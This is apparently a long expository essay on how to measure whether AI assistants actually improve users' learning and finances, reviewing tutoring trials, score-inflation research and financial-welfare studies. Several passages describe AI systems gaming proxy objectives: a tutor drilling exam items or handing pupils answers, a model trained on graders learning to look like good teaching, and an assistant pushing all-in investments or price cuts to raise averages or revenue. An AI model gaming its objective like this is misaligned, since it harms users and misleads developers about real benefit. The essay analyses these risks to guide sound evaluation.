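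A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because whether a 70% forecast gets a penalty of 0.09 or 0.49 depends on luck. Over many forecasts, we can check whether the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. But a person can be perfectly calibrated and know very little. If 60% of cafés survive three years, someone who says 60% about every café is calibrated and has an average penalty of 0.24. Someone who correctly gives half the cafés a 90% chance and the other half a 30% chance is also calibrated, but her average penalty is 0.15. The Brier score therefore rewards knowing which cafés are more likely to survive, as well as calibration.

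The nurse does best under the rule by reporting her honest forecast, but an assistant could still raise her score without teaching her. The assistant could tell her which number to enter, but then the company would be scoring the assistant's forecast. It could also encourage her to forecast only near-certainties. The company therefore has to choose the questions itself and ask them when she has no help. Instead of waiting three years, the company can ask how sure she is that a café's tenant usually pays for repairs, and score her confidence against the known answer the same day.

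### If the tool knows the answer

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and consults it when he needs one. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he can be said to believe what is written in it. On this view, a nurse who always has an assistant on her phone might know how to calculate a break-even point even if she can't do it alone. We don't usually think less of accountants for using spreadsheets, and an exam without them would be a poor measure of how well accountants do their jobs.

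One argument against counting such knowledge is that an assistant differs from a notebook. Otto wrote his notebook himself and has good reason to trust it, while an assistant can make mistakes that only someone who knows the subject would notice. A company can also change the assistant or raise its price. The nurse also has to know that break-even points exist before she thinks to ask about one. People who value knowledge for its own sake will add that understanding how a business works is worth more than owning a device that can explain it.

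Short experiments suggest that one of the two kinds of knowledge can improve without the other. In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change*, people using ChatGPT did better at crosswords, trivia and problem-solving, but they improved no more than a control group on standardised tests of problem-solving and verbal comprehension. That isn't surprising after such brief use, and it doesn't show what years of use would do.

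Whether to test people with or without an AI assistant probably depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants correct invoices can reasonably test staff with the tools they will have at work. A company that wants to know whether its assistant makes users more knowledgeable should test them without it, because a score obtained with the assistant partly measures the assistant. If the company counted that score, it would get credit for making users dependent. A useful intermediate test is to give users an assistant whose answers contain deliberate mistakes and count how many they catch.

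### Practice scores, feelings and ratings

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments on why performance during practice is a poor guide to learning. It defines learning as a relatively lasting change in what a person knows or can do. People can learn without visibly improving during practice, and they can improve quickly during practice but retain very little.

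*The shuffling of mathematics problems improves learning* (Rohrer and Taylor, 2007) describes a small experiment that shows how much scores during practice can differ from scores on a later test. The researchers taught college students to find the volumes of four unfamiliar solids. Students who practised one kind of solid at a time got 89% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% for students who practised a mixture. On a test a week later, the first group got only 20% right and the second got 63%. Mixed practice is harder because students have to work out which formula to use, as they do in the test. An app that chose exercises to maximise correct answers during practice would therefore not mix the kinds of problem.

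People's sense of how much they have learned can be just as misleading. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) compared two ways of teaching the same material to physics students at Harvard, who were assigned to them at random. Some students listened to an experienced lecturer explain the solutions to problems, while others first tried to solve the same problems in small groups. Those who tried the problems first scored roughly half a standard deviation higher on a test at the end of the class, but felt that they had learned less, by a similar margin. A clear explanation is easy to follow, and students apparently took this ease as a sign that they could now solve the problem themselves. An AI assistant optimised for how much people feel they have learned could therefore favour clear explanations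 even when people would learn more by trying the problems first.

Student ratings also fail to predict how well students do in later courses. The United States Air Force Academy assigns students to professors at random and gives everyone in a course the same exam. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) tracks over 10,000 students there from introductory courses into the compulsory courses that built on them. Some professors raised scores in the introductory course but left their students worse prepared for the next one. These professors tended to be less experienced, and students rated them more highly. A university that promoted staff on ratings, or even on scores in the first exam, would have favoured some professors whose students did worse later.

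Performance is still some evidence of learning, since a student who can't solve a single problem even with hints is unlikely to pass the exam. But a company needs a measure that ranks two versions correctly, and in all of these comparisons the easily collected signal ranked them in the wrong order.

### When schools depend on the scores

An unaided exam is a much better measure than a rating, but experience with schools and teachers shows that it can become less reliable when something depends on the result, as Campbell's law predicts. The education researcher Daniel Koretz has spent much of his career studying *score inflation*, in which test scores rise more than students' knowledge does.

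In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues studied an American school district that pressed its schools hard to raise scores. When the district switched to a similar test from another publisher, scores fell by about half a school year, then recovered over the next few years as teachers got to know the new test. The researchers then gave the old test to some pupils, who did about as badly on it as earlier pupils had on the new test in its first year. At each point, pupils were well prepared for the test the district was using but much less prepared for an equivalent one.

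Koretz likens a test to an opinion poll, because both use a small sample to estimate something much larger. A vocabulary test might use 40 words to estimate how many of 10,000 common words a pupil knows. A pupil who knows 6,000 should get about 24 right. If her teacher finds out which words are on the test and teaches her the other 16, she scores 40 and appears to know all 10,000, though she has learned only 16 more words. This can happen without cheating, since a teacher can learn from past papers what tends to come up.

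In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating by teachers in Chicago's test records. They searched for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose pupils gave suspiciously similar strings of answers. They estimated that a teacher or administrator seriously cheated in at least 4–5% of elementary school classes each year, and that cheating became more common when incentives increased even slightly. When the city retested some of the suspected classes under supervision, much of their apparent progress disappeared.

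An AI tutor rewarded for exam results could do what the teachers did. It could drill whatever tends to come up in the exam, and if pupils took the test on their own computers, it could give them the answers. The remedies are also the same: new questions each time, supervision, and an occasional second test that nobody had reason to prepare for. Koretz and his colleagues could detect the score inflation only because they had another test.

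### What AI tutors have done to exam results

The best-known trial of AI in schools found opposite effects on practice and on the exam. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, later published in the journal PNAS, gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The trial took place in autumn 2023 and involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, with four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students had an ordinary chatbot, others had a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions, and a control group had no AI. Everyone then took an exam without it. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results from the 2024 version of the paper:

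| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 127% more | About the same |

A company that judged the two chatbots by practice scores would wrongly conclude that both were a great success. Students who had used AI, including high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The hints solved the main problem with the ordinary chatbot, that students could get it to do the exercises for them. But they produced no improvement on the exam to match the huge improvement in practice.

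GPT-4 is an old model now, and later trials are more encouraging. In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes ran a trial with 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont. Each student learned about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and wrote an essay on the topic. Half of them could use any AI tool and were given an account with GPT-4o. In a test without AI straight afterwards, these students scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than the others, and a week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. This is surprising after the Turkish result, because they could have asked ChatGPT to write the whole essay.

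The students' own ratings of their knowledge did not reflect the gain. After the session, the two groups' ratings differed by only 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Students who had not been given AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25 points, about five times the measured effect, while those who had used it guessed 4 points.

How students used the AI seems to have mattered. Contractor and Reyes classified 49% of the AI users as having worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and 32% as having let it do the work. Those who let it do the work wrote better essays by 0.54 standard deviations while they had AI, but a week later, without it, their advantage was 0.02. Students chose for themselves how to use the tool, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. We therefore cannot infer from the trial how much a company would gain by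 steering everyone towards explanations.

There are other reasons for caution. With about 100 students in each group, the true effect on the first test could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to half a standard deviation. Students with AI were also 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during that test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could account for up to a third of the immediate gain. Everyone had the same 35 minutes, but at home many students would use AI to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework scores but lowered exam results. The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast and did unusually well on it.

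Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments, which averaged a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The gains tended to come from tools that coached students, and the losses from tools that could do the practice for them. Using a better model may not increase the gains. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that pooled earlier studies, found no significant difference between the effects of GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5. But none of these experiments directly measured the effects of the much more capable models of 2026.

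### A tutor that chooses the next problem

Most of these tools respond only when a student asks something, but a trial in Taipei tested one that decides what the student should practise. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools. All students had the same lectures and the same chatbot, which the researchers instructed to withhold answers until a student had made a real effort. GPT-4o drafted the practice problems, and teaching assistants checked them. Half the students got the problems in a fixed sequence from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem for the other half.

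The algorithm kept a running estimate of where the student started, how fast she was learning and how good she could become. Older tutoring software usually updates this kind of estimate from right and wrong answers alone. That works badly for programming, where almost everyone's first attempt fails, often because of a missing bracket. Chung and colleagues therefore had a language model read the student's attempts and her conversations with the chatbot to estimate how many serious attempts she had needed and whether she was trying to understand or just trying to get the answer. The algorithm then simulated many possible sequences of problems, picked the one with the highest predicted mastery and gave her the first problem in it. After she solved that problem, it repeated the process.

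In a written exam without AI, students with the personalised sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. Chung and colleagues say this is equivalent to six to nine months of schooling by some estimates, though such conversions are very rough. A more useful comparison is the median effect of 0.10 that Contractor and Reyes report for 747 randomised trials in education. The result covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, because the researchers excluded students who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or were not comparable for other reasons. Similar shares dropped out of both groups. The Hechinger Report notes that all the students were volunteers and beginners gained more than those who already knew some Python.

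This trial tested the sequence, so it doesn't show that students with an AI tutor learn more than students without one. It is still the most relevant of these trials to what a system can safely optimise, because the algorithm was maximising a measure of learning. Two features of the design made this fairly safe. The algorithm could only choose among four levels of difficulty, which left it few ways to raise predicted mastery without teaching anything. External graders also marked the final exam, so the researchers could check whether the students had learned more or the algorithm had merely predicted that they would.

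Chung and colleagues' analysis of the trial also suggests that students with the personalised sequence learned more because they were more engaged in their practice. Engagement with suitably hard problems may well help people learn, but that doesn't make time in an app a good objective.

### OpenAI's trial and its new measure

OpenAI has tested *study mode*, a ChatGPT setting that guides students through problems with questions and hints. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised trial with over 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. A control group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. The other students got one of two variants of study mode for a session of about 40 minutes before each exam.

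In microeconomics, students offered study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group, which would mean an average of 69 marks if the control group averaged 60. In neuroscience they scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily have been chance, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time. OpenAI compared all students offered study mode with all those who weren't, regardless of how much they used it. This is the right comparison for a company deciding what to release, because students don't benefit from a tutor they don't use. But OpenAI described the analysis as unfinished, and an exam taken straight after studying is weak evidence of how much students will remember later.

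OpenAI drew a similar conclusion about the limits of a single exam, and in March 2026 announced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, developed with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE Initiative. Its software picks out moments in real conversations when a student seems to be learning, and automated graders score each one on whether the student achieved her aim and whether the exchange followed good teaching practice. Other graders track the same student over time for changes in traits such as persistence and planning. Students also take established tests of memory, critical thinking and creativity, and schools can add exam results.

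These parts differ a lot in how reliable they would remain under optimisation. The established tests and school exams measure what a student can do. The graders mostly judge the conversation, which can follow good teaching practice without the student learning anything. The hints in the Turkish trial also followed good teaching practice. This matters because OpenAI wants to use the suite to improve its models as well as to study them. A model trained on the graders' scores would become good at conversations that look like good teaching, without necessarily becoming a better teacher.

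A Durham University commentary, *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, objects that a company that has to invent a new measure to show that its product works invites questions about the measure and the company's motives. This suspicion is reasonable, because a developer that designs a measure with many parts can emphasise whichever parts turn out well. SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* also reports that OpenAI intends the research to inform its own products. But OpenAI already had an encouraging exam result in one subject and could have stopped there, and one exam does miss whether students remember the material or give up more easily later. It helps that two universities are involved, but it would help more if they decided in advance which outcome counts as success and could publish the results whatever they were.

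The first large test is in Estonia, whose AI Leap programme gave upper secondary students an app built on ChatGPT. OpenAI said that researchers would study the suite with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18, but that is roughly the number in the two year groups the programme covered. In a review of the programme's first year, Ivo Visak, the head of AI Leap, says that over 9,000 students are taking part in the Tartu study and that there are no grounds yet for claiming the app has improved learning. He expects the first substantial answers at the end of 2026.

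The programme does have evidence about whether students like the app. They rated it 3.07 out of 5, and their most common complaint was that it asks too many questions. *AI Leap project lead*, from the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, reports that students told researchers it was "really annoying". ERR's interviewer had asked the app for a novelist's pseudonyms, and it asked why he needed them. Many students went back to ordinary ChatGPT. Jaan Aru, who leads the Tartu study, said in Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* that guiding students step by step supports learning better, but that they may not prefer it.

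If Aru is right, a company that chose between the two apps by satisfaction would pick the one that teaches less. But a low rating isn't evidence that the app works. Some of its questions, such as asking why a student wants a list of pseudonyms, probably annoy students without teaching them much. By autumn 2026, only about one in six students with a licence used the app each week, according to ERR's *TI-Hüpe otsib kahe miljoni euro eest koolide AI-rakenduse edasiarendajat*. At that rate, even an excellent app would barely change the average exam result.

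The same article reports that the contract with OpenAI ends in February 2027 and that the programme is looking for a supplier to continue the app. Estonia therefore has a practical reason to want a measure that doesn't depend on any one developer. If another company wins the contract, tests that students take on paper or in a neutral system will still allow a comparison with the old app, but scores from software built around ChatGPT conversations may no longer be comparable.

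### Which measure for which use

A company can use practice data for monitoring, as long as it doesn't treat high scores as evidence of learning. The most informative warning is a growing gap between what people achieve with the assistant and what they can do alone. To track this gap, the company could invite a small random sample of users each month to answer a few questions without help, and compare those answers with their work in the app. A rise in homework that students finish unusually fast and well would be another reason to look more closely. These signals are too crude to rank two versions of the assistant, but they can show that something has gone wrong.

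The company needs a randomised trial to choose between versions. The trial should end with an unaided test, at least a week after the teaching and preferably later. People outside the team that built the product should write the questions, which should be new and include some that require transfer. Asking students how confident they are in each answer lets the company measure calibration too, with very little extra effort.

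Such a trial needs far fewer people than one based on life satisfaction. By the rule of thumb used earlier, detecting a gain of 0.15 standard deviations takes about 16/0.15², or roughly 700 people per arm, compared with 25,600 for a gain of 0.05 points in life satisfaction. Most existing trials have had fewer than 700. Chung and colleagues cite a review in which about 89% of comparisons had fewer than 100 students per arm, too few to reliably detect a gain smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. The differences between two versions of the same tutor may also be much smaller than 0.15 standard deviations, and to detect a difference of 0.03, the company would need nearly 18,000 people per arm.

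So far, the evidence supports training on a measure of learning only where a system chooses among practice problems that people have checked and an outside exam confirms the result. A general assistant has far more freedom. If a company rewarded it for users' unaided answers a week later, it might teach them well, or it might drill them on the kind of question that tends to appear in the follow-up. Drawing fresh questions from a large bank would make drilling less effective. As with surveys, the company would have to count everyone who started, so that losing weaker students doesn't raise the average. It would also need an exam that is not used in training, and would have to stop training if follow-up scores kept rising but exam scores did not.

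Even a very good test of learning is an incomplete objective, so an AI that optimises it can work against users. For example, it might give a Spanish lesson to someone who only wants a letter from her landlord translated.

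## Measuring financial welfare

A bank knows its customers' balances to the penny, so measures of money usually contain much less random error than answers to questions about happiness. It is harder to tell whether a larger balance means a better life. For example, a nurse who empties her account to pay for an operation that lets her walk without pain may be better off, even though she has less money.

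### Five measures and what they miss

Economists measure how well off people are in several ways, and each leaves something out:

- *Income* is the money a person receives over a period. It ignores what she does to earn it. If the nurse earned £35,000 at the hospital for 37.5 hours a week and now earns £38,000 from the café for 66 hours, her income has risen but her hourly pay has fallen from about £18 to about £11.
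- *Consumption* is the value of the goods and services she uses. It is often a better guide to her standard of living than income, because she can draw on savings in a bad month. But it also rises when she spends on a credit card she can't pay off.
- *Net worth* is everything she owns minus everything she owes. A newly qualified doctor with student loans may have a negative net worth and excellent prospects, while someone whose wealth is all in her house may be unable to pay for a new boiler.
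- *Financial security* is her ability to pay her bills and cope with a shock, such as losing her job. A person can be very secure because she never spends money on anything she would enjoy.
- *Consumer surplus* is the most she would have paid for something minus what she did pay. If she would have paid £30 for a concert ticket that cost £12, her surplus is £18. It assumes that she knows what is good for her, and it gives more weight to the wishes of rich people, who can afford to pay more.

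These measures can give different results for the same decision. On the day the nurse puts £20,000 into the café, her net worth hardly changes, because her share of the business is worth about as much as the cash she gave up. Her income and consumption don't change either. But she is much less secure, because she can't use her share to pay for something like car repairs.

### Why average wealth is a dangerous objective

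Suppose an assistant recommends an investment that is equally likely to triple a user's wealth or cut it to a fifth. A user with £20,000 would end up with either £60,000 or £4,000, an average of £32,000, which is 1.6 times what she started with. A company that trained its assistant to raise average wealth would want it to recommend this investment to everyone.

Most people would be wise to refuse, because money has diminishing value. An extra £1,000 matters much more to someone with £4,000 than to someone with £60,000. Economists represent this with a *utility function*, which turns an amount of money into the benefit a person gets from it. A common choice is the logarithm, which makes every doubling of wealth worth the same and has roughly the shape that Killingsworth found for income and happiness. The nurse's expected utility is then

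½ ln 60,000 + ½ ln 4,000 = ln √(60,000 × 4,000) ≈ ln 15,492

So making the investment is worth the same to her as having £15,492 for certain. It raises her expected wealth by 60%, but it is as bad for her as losing about 22.5% of her wealth for certain.

The same investment can be good for her if she risks less. If she puts in £7,500 and keeps the rest in the bank, she ends up with £35,000 or £14,000. That gamble is worth as much to her as having about £22,100 for certain, a gain of nearly 11%. With logarithmic utility, £7,500 is the best amount for her to invest. An assistant that maximised average wealth would always tell her to invest everything, because each extra pound she invests adds 60p to her average wealth.

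This answer also depends on what counts as her wealth. Suppose she keeps her hospital job, with future earnings worth £180,000 today. If she invests all her savings, her total resources become either £240,000 or £184,000. That gamble is worth as much to her as a certain £210,000 or so, so she should accept. A company that sees only her savings account would give her the wrong advice. People also differ in how much they dislike risk. For a more cautious person, whose utility is −1 divided by her wealth, staking everything is as bad as a certain loss of 62.5%.

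Averages across users can also hide large losses. If 1,000 users each put all their wealth into separate investments of this kind, about 500 of them lose four fifths of it, while average wealth rises by 60%. If they all do this ten times in a row, the expected average is 110 times what they started with, but the median user has lost 92%, and only about 38% of users are expected to have gained anything. More than half of the expected total comes from the roughly one user in a thousand who wins every time.

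The company would notice this if it looked at the median and at the share of users who lost money. But neither measure would help if the assistant had led everyone to buy the same investment, because they would all gain or lose money together. A trial in a good year would then show no losses.

### When one number improves and another gets worse

A product can improve the measure its designers track and leave people no better off. *Side Effects of Nudging* (Medina, 2021) studied a financial management platform in Brazil that reminded users of upcoming credit card payments. The reminders cut late-payment fees by 14%, but overdraft fees on current accounts rose by 9%, apparently because some people overdrew their accounts to pay the card on time.

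The harm fell mostly on users who had overdrawn their accounts before, who probably had the least money to spare. Their total fees rose by 5%, while everyone else's fell by 15%. If each group had been paying half of all fees, the total would have dropped by 5%, and the company could have reported that its reminders saved users money.

Another experiment tried to get people to pay off their credit cards faster. Many cardholders set up an automatic payment of the monthly minimum, which avoids late fees but clears the debt slowly. In *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers*, Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues tested a sign-up process that made this option less visible. After six months, the share of cardholders who paid exactly the minimum was 23% lower, but credit card debt had not fallen significantly.

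There were several reasons. Many people chose an automatic payment only slightly above the minimum, and those who paid automatically made fewer extra payments by hand. Others didn't set up automatic payments at all, so they missed more payments. This is a clear case of the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because people who pay only the minimum tend to stay in debt, but getting them to pay a slightly different amount did little to reduce that debt.

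Automatic saving is a better policy, though its benefits shrink when researchers follow people for longer. Many American employers enrol new staff in a 401(k) retirement savings plan unless they opt out, and some also raise each person's contribution automatically every year. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, examined nine such plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6% of income, and automatic increases by another 0.3%. The earlier estimate for automatic enrolment was 2.2%, according to InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*. For someone earning $50,000, the estimated increase therefore falls from $1,100 a year to $300.

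The plans' own records look better because they leave out what happens later. People often change jobs before they have earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and many withdraw their savings when they leave. Only 40% of the employees due to get an automatic increase accepted the first one, and more opted out later. A company that judged a savings app by deposits would also overlook withdrawals. But withdrawing money isn't always a failure. Someone who has just lost her job may need it far more now than at 70, and a falling balance doesn't show whether she spent it on rent or on a holiday.

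People who save more don't always borrow more as a result. *Does Saving Cause Borrowing?* (Medina and Pagel, 2023) analysed an experiment in which a bank sent text messages encouraging 3.1 million customers to save. The customers who responded most raised their savings by 5.1% and spent less, and their credit card debt did not change. But some of them might have done better to pay off the card. A person who keeps £1,000 in savings at 4% interest while owing £1,000 at 24% loses £200 a year.

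A company could avoid many of these errors by counting everything a user owns, owes and pays in fees. In practice it sees only the accounts she has connected to its product, and a system that optimises only those accounts isn't penalised for moving a problem to another one.

### A trial that gave people $1,000 a month

One of the best tests of these measures comes from a trial that simply gave people money. The research organisation OpenResearch worked with two charities in Illinois and Texas to pay 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020, while a control group of 2,000 people got $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes below three times the federal poverty level. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, combined regular surveys with credit records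 to compare the groups:

| Measure | Effect of the larger payment |
|---|---|
| Earnings | Down about $210 a month |
| Total income, including the payment | Up about $740 a month |
| Recorded spending | Up about $310 a month |
| Net worth | Down about $1,000, with wide uncertainty |
| Credit score | Up 6 points |
| Missed debt payments and bankruptcies | No change |
| Self-rated financial health | Up at first, with no significant difference by the third year |

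The programme looks harmful if judged by earnings but successful if judged by spending. In a companion paper, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues conclude that people worked moderately less and did not seem to replace the work with other productive activities. But people also want free time. A parent who gives up an evening shift to be at home may think it the best thing the money bought, even though her decision appears only as a loss when measured by income.

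The programme barely changed people's net worth, even though each person in the main group received about $34,000 more than someone in the control group. Their savings rose a little, but so did their debts. They also spent more on food, rent and transport, more of them moved house, and their gifts and loans to family and charity went up by 25%. Their spending became steadier from month to month. Net worth doesn't reflect these changes, because it measures only what is left at the end.

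Spending and self-rated financial health moved in opposite directions. The payments raised spending most in the third year, by $330 a month, but by then the improvement in self-rated financial health had faded. Bartik and colleagues suggest that people may have felt less secure because they knew the payments were about to stop, and most had little in savings. If so, their worry was justified, and it was a better guide to their future finances than their spending was.

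The trial also shows that researchers can't always record money exactly. Bartik and colleagues couldn't trace almost half of the extra money to recorded spending, reduced earnings or changes in net worth. They think most of it was spending that people forgot or didn't report. After adjusting for this, they estimate that 38 to 50 cents of each dollar went on things people use up quickly, such as food, and 18 to 24 cents on longer-lasting purchases.

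Balances would be a noisy outcome for a trial even if they were perfectly accurate, because people's wealth varies so much. With 3,000 participants, Bartik and colleagues could rule out only an increase in net worth of more than $5,700, about a sixth of the extra money. If the savings of an app's users had a standard deviation of £50,000, a company would need 160,000 people in each arm to detect an average gain of £500, by the rule of thumb for sample sizes. Adjusting for earlier balances would reduce that number a lot, since someone with large savings in January usually still has them in June.

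Using the logarithm of net worth would give very rich users less weight, but the logarithm of zero is undefined. The median participant in the cash trial had a net worth of about zero when the trial began, so an assistant built to raise the logarithm of net worth would have no usable measure for the people who most need help. The logarithm of consumption works better because everybody consumes something.

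### Asking people how secure they feel

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US government agency, developed the Financial Well-Being Scale, a survey that covers aspects of financial life that bank records don't show. The scale's technical report (CFPB, 2017) defines financial wellbeing as being able to meet one's obligations, feel secure about the future and make choices that allow one to enjoy life. The definition came from interviews with 59 consumers and 30 people who work in the field, such as financial counsellors. The researchers then wrote 47 questions and cut them to ten after surveying more than 14,000 people.

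Four of the ten items are positive. They ask whether people could handle a major unexpected expense, are securing their financial future, can enjoy life because of how they manage their money, and have money left over at the end of the month. The other six ask whether people:

- feel they will never have the things they want
- are just getting by
- worry that their money won't last
- would find it a strain to buy someone a gift
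- are behind with their finances
- feel that their finances control their life

People choose one of five answers to each question, such as "always" or "never". The scoring gives more weight to the questions that are most closely related to the others. It also allows for differences between age groups, and between answers given online and by telephone. The result is

score = 50 + 15 × θ

where θ (theta) is how many standard deviations the person is above or below the average for adults under 62 who answer online. For example, if someone aged 62 or over answers only one question, and tells a telephone interviewer that being able to handle a major expense describes her very well, θ is 0.675 and she scores 60.

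The full scale has a reliability of about 0.9, much higher than the 0.59 that Krueger and Schkade found for a single life satisfaction question. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Krueger and Schkade compared answers two weeks apart, while the CFPB used a single survey. Even with a reliability of 0.9, the random part of a score has a standard deviation of nearly 5 points. The CFPB's user guide, *Measuring financial well-being*, warns that small changes in one person's score may not mean anything. A trial can average out this noise, and about 3,600 people per arm would be enough to detect a one-point difference.

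To check validity, the researchers compared people's scores with their answers to other questions:

| Other question | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|
| Confidence in finding $2,000 within a month | 0.64 |
| Rating of own financial situation | 0.63 |
| Three months' expenses set aside | 0.54 |
| Household income | 0.38 |
| Debt in collections | −0.30 |
| Unable to afford food at some time in the past year | −0.43 |

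All of these correlations have the expected sign, and the one with income is low enough to suggest that the scale measures more than income. But the people who filled in the scale also supplied all the other answers, including the one about debt, and someone who is gloomy about her finances may give gloomy answers throughout. Comparing scores with bank records would be a stricter test.

A more serious weakness of the scale as a target is that a user's score rises if she learns to want less, just as her life satisfaction would. This happens because the scale's designers left out all amounts of money so that people could answer by their own standards. An assistant could also raise her score by telling her not to worry about whether her savings will last, which would be good advice for some people but would seriously harm others. Answers to factual questions, such as whether she is behind with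 her bills, are harder to influence in this way, and a company could check some of them. The CFPB's guide says that the scale should supplement direct measures such as debt reduction, not replace them.

Heck and colleagues at the CFPB proposed that completing the short version of the questionnaire could itself affect how people feel about their finances, because four of its five statements are negative. A company should therefore give both arms of a trial the same version, equally often.

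### What a free product is worth

These measures are of little use for valuing a free product. If an assistant helps the nurse write a difficult letter for free, neither her income nor her spending goes up. Economists can instead ask how much someone would have to pay her to give up the product for a month. This amount is her *willingness to accept*, and for a free product it is an estimate of her consumer surplus.

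People might exaggerate if they thought a high answer would get them more money. Researchers can prevent this by drawing a random price after a user answers. If the price is at least as high as the amount she named, she receives the price and gives up the product. Otherwise, she keeps the product and receives no money. Suppose the product is an AI assistant worth £40 a month to her. If she says £60 and the price is £50, she misses a chance to gain £10. If she says £20 and the price is £30, she has to give up something worth £40 for £30. As with the Brier score, she does best by answering honestly.

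But an honest answer can still be misleading. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students how much they valued TikTok and Instagram. According to the Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026), users wanted an average of $55 to give up TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students kept using it, and $39 if fewer of them were using it. But users would have paid an average of $24 to have TikTok deactivated for the whole campus for four weeks. Including students who didn't use TikTok raised that average to $43.

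These answers are consistent because they compare different situations. A student who leaves alone misses jokes, plans and gossip that everyone else knows about. The $55 includes the value of avoiding that loss, which would not exist if nobody used TikTok. The standard measure would therefore show a benefit of $5,500 for every 100 users, even though those users would together pay $2,400 to get rid of the platform. In their 2026 policy brief, Bursztyn and colleagues call this a "product market trap" and name the fear of missing out as a key cause.

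The study covers students on American campuses, and people who use TikTok to run a business might answer very differently. Some uses of AI assistants could create a similar trap. If every job applicant uses one to polish a cover letter, nobody gains an advantage, but each would want to be paid to go without it alone. Dependence on the assistant can also raise a user's willingness to accept, just as it can increase her return visits.

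### AI advice for small businesses

Profit seems a more natural objective than consumer surplus for an assistant that gives business advice. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested it in Kenya in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. In 2023 they recruited 640 owners of small businesses such as fast-food shops and poultry farms. Half could use WhatsApp to put questions to an assistant built on GPT-4, which replied with three to five suggestions each time. The others got a business training guide, to make it less likely that only the assistant's users would report better figures out of gratitude. They chose a guide because earlier research had found that such guides almost never affect results.

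Over the next two months, Otis and colleagues surveyed the owners four times about their revenue and profits. They detected no average effect, and whether their estimate was positive or negative depended on how strictly they capped extreme values. But a company that looked only at the average would have missed the harm to weaker businesses. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

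The weaker and stronger business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The weaker owners were especially likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more. The stronger owners chose ideas that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

Cutting prices can raise a business's revenue and still lose it money. Suppose the nurse's café sells coffee for £3 a cup, the ingredients cost £1, and it covers its monthly rent and wages of £6,000 by selling 3,000 cups. The assistant suggests lowering the price to £2.50, and sales rise to 3,800 cups a month. Revenue goes up from £9,000 to £9,500, but each cup now contributes only £1.50 towards rent and wages, so the café loses £300 a month. An assistant trained to raise revenue would keep giving this advice.

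The size of these effects is weak evidence about current assistants, which are much better than GPT-4 and might ask about an owner's costs before suggesting a price cut. But advice can also fail because of what the owner does with it. The average owner in Kenya received nearly two dozen suggestions and had to choose among them, so experts who graded the suggestions one by one could have approved of most of them and still missed the harm.

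## What happens to users when AI is optimised for their approval

A café owner in Kenya could like an assistant's advice to cut her prices and still lose money by following it. Users' approval of an answer as they read it is the cheapest proxy for wellbeing that a company can collect, and companies have already tuned products with hundreds of millions of users to increase it. Researchers can now use several trials to compare what people liked with how they were doing days or weeks later.

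### Two selves and the length of a visit

Before chatbots, platforms mostly inferred approval from behaviour, assuming that people who kept scrolling liked what they saw. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this inference can fail even when a platform is trying to make its users happy. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or she may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

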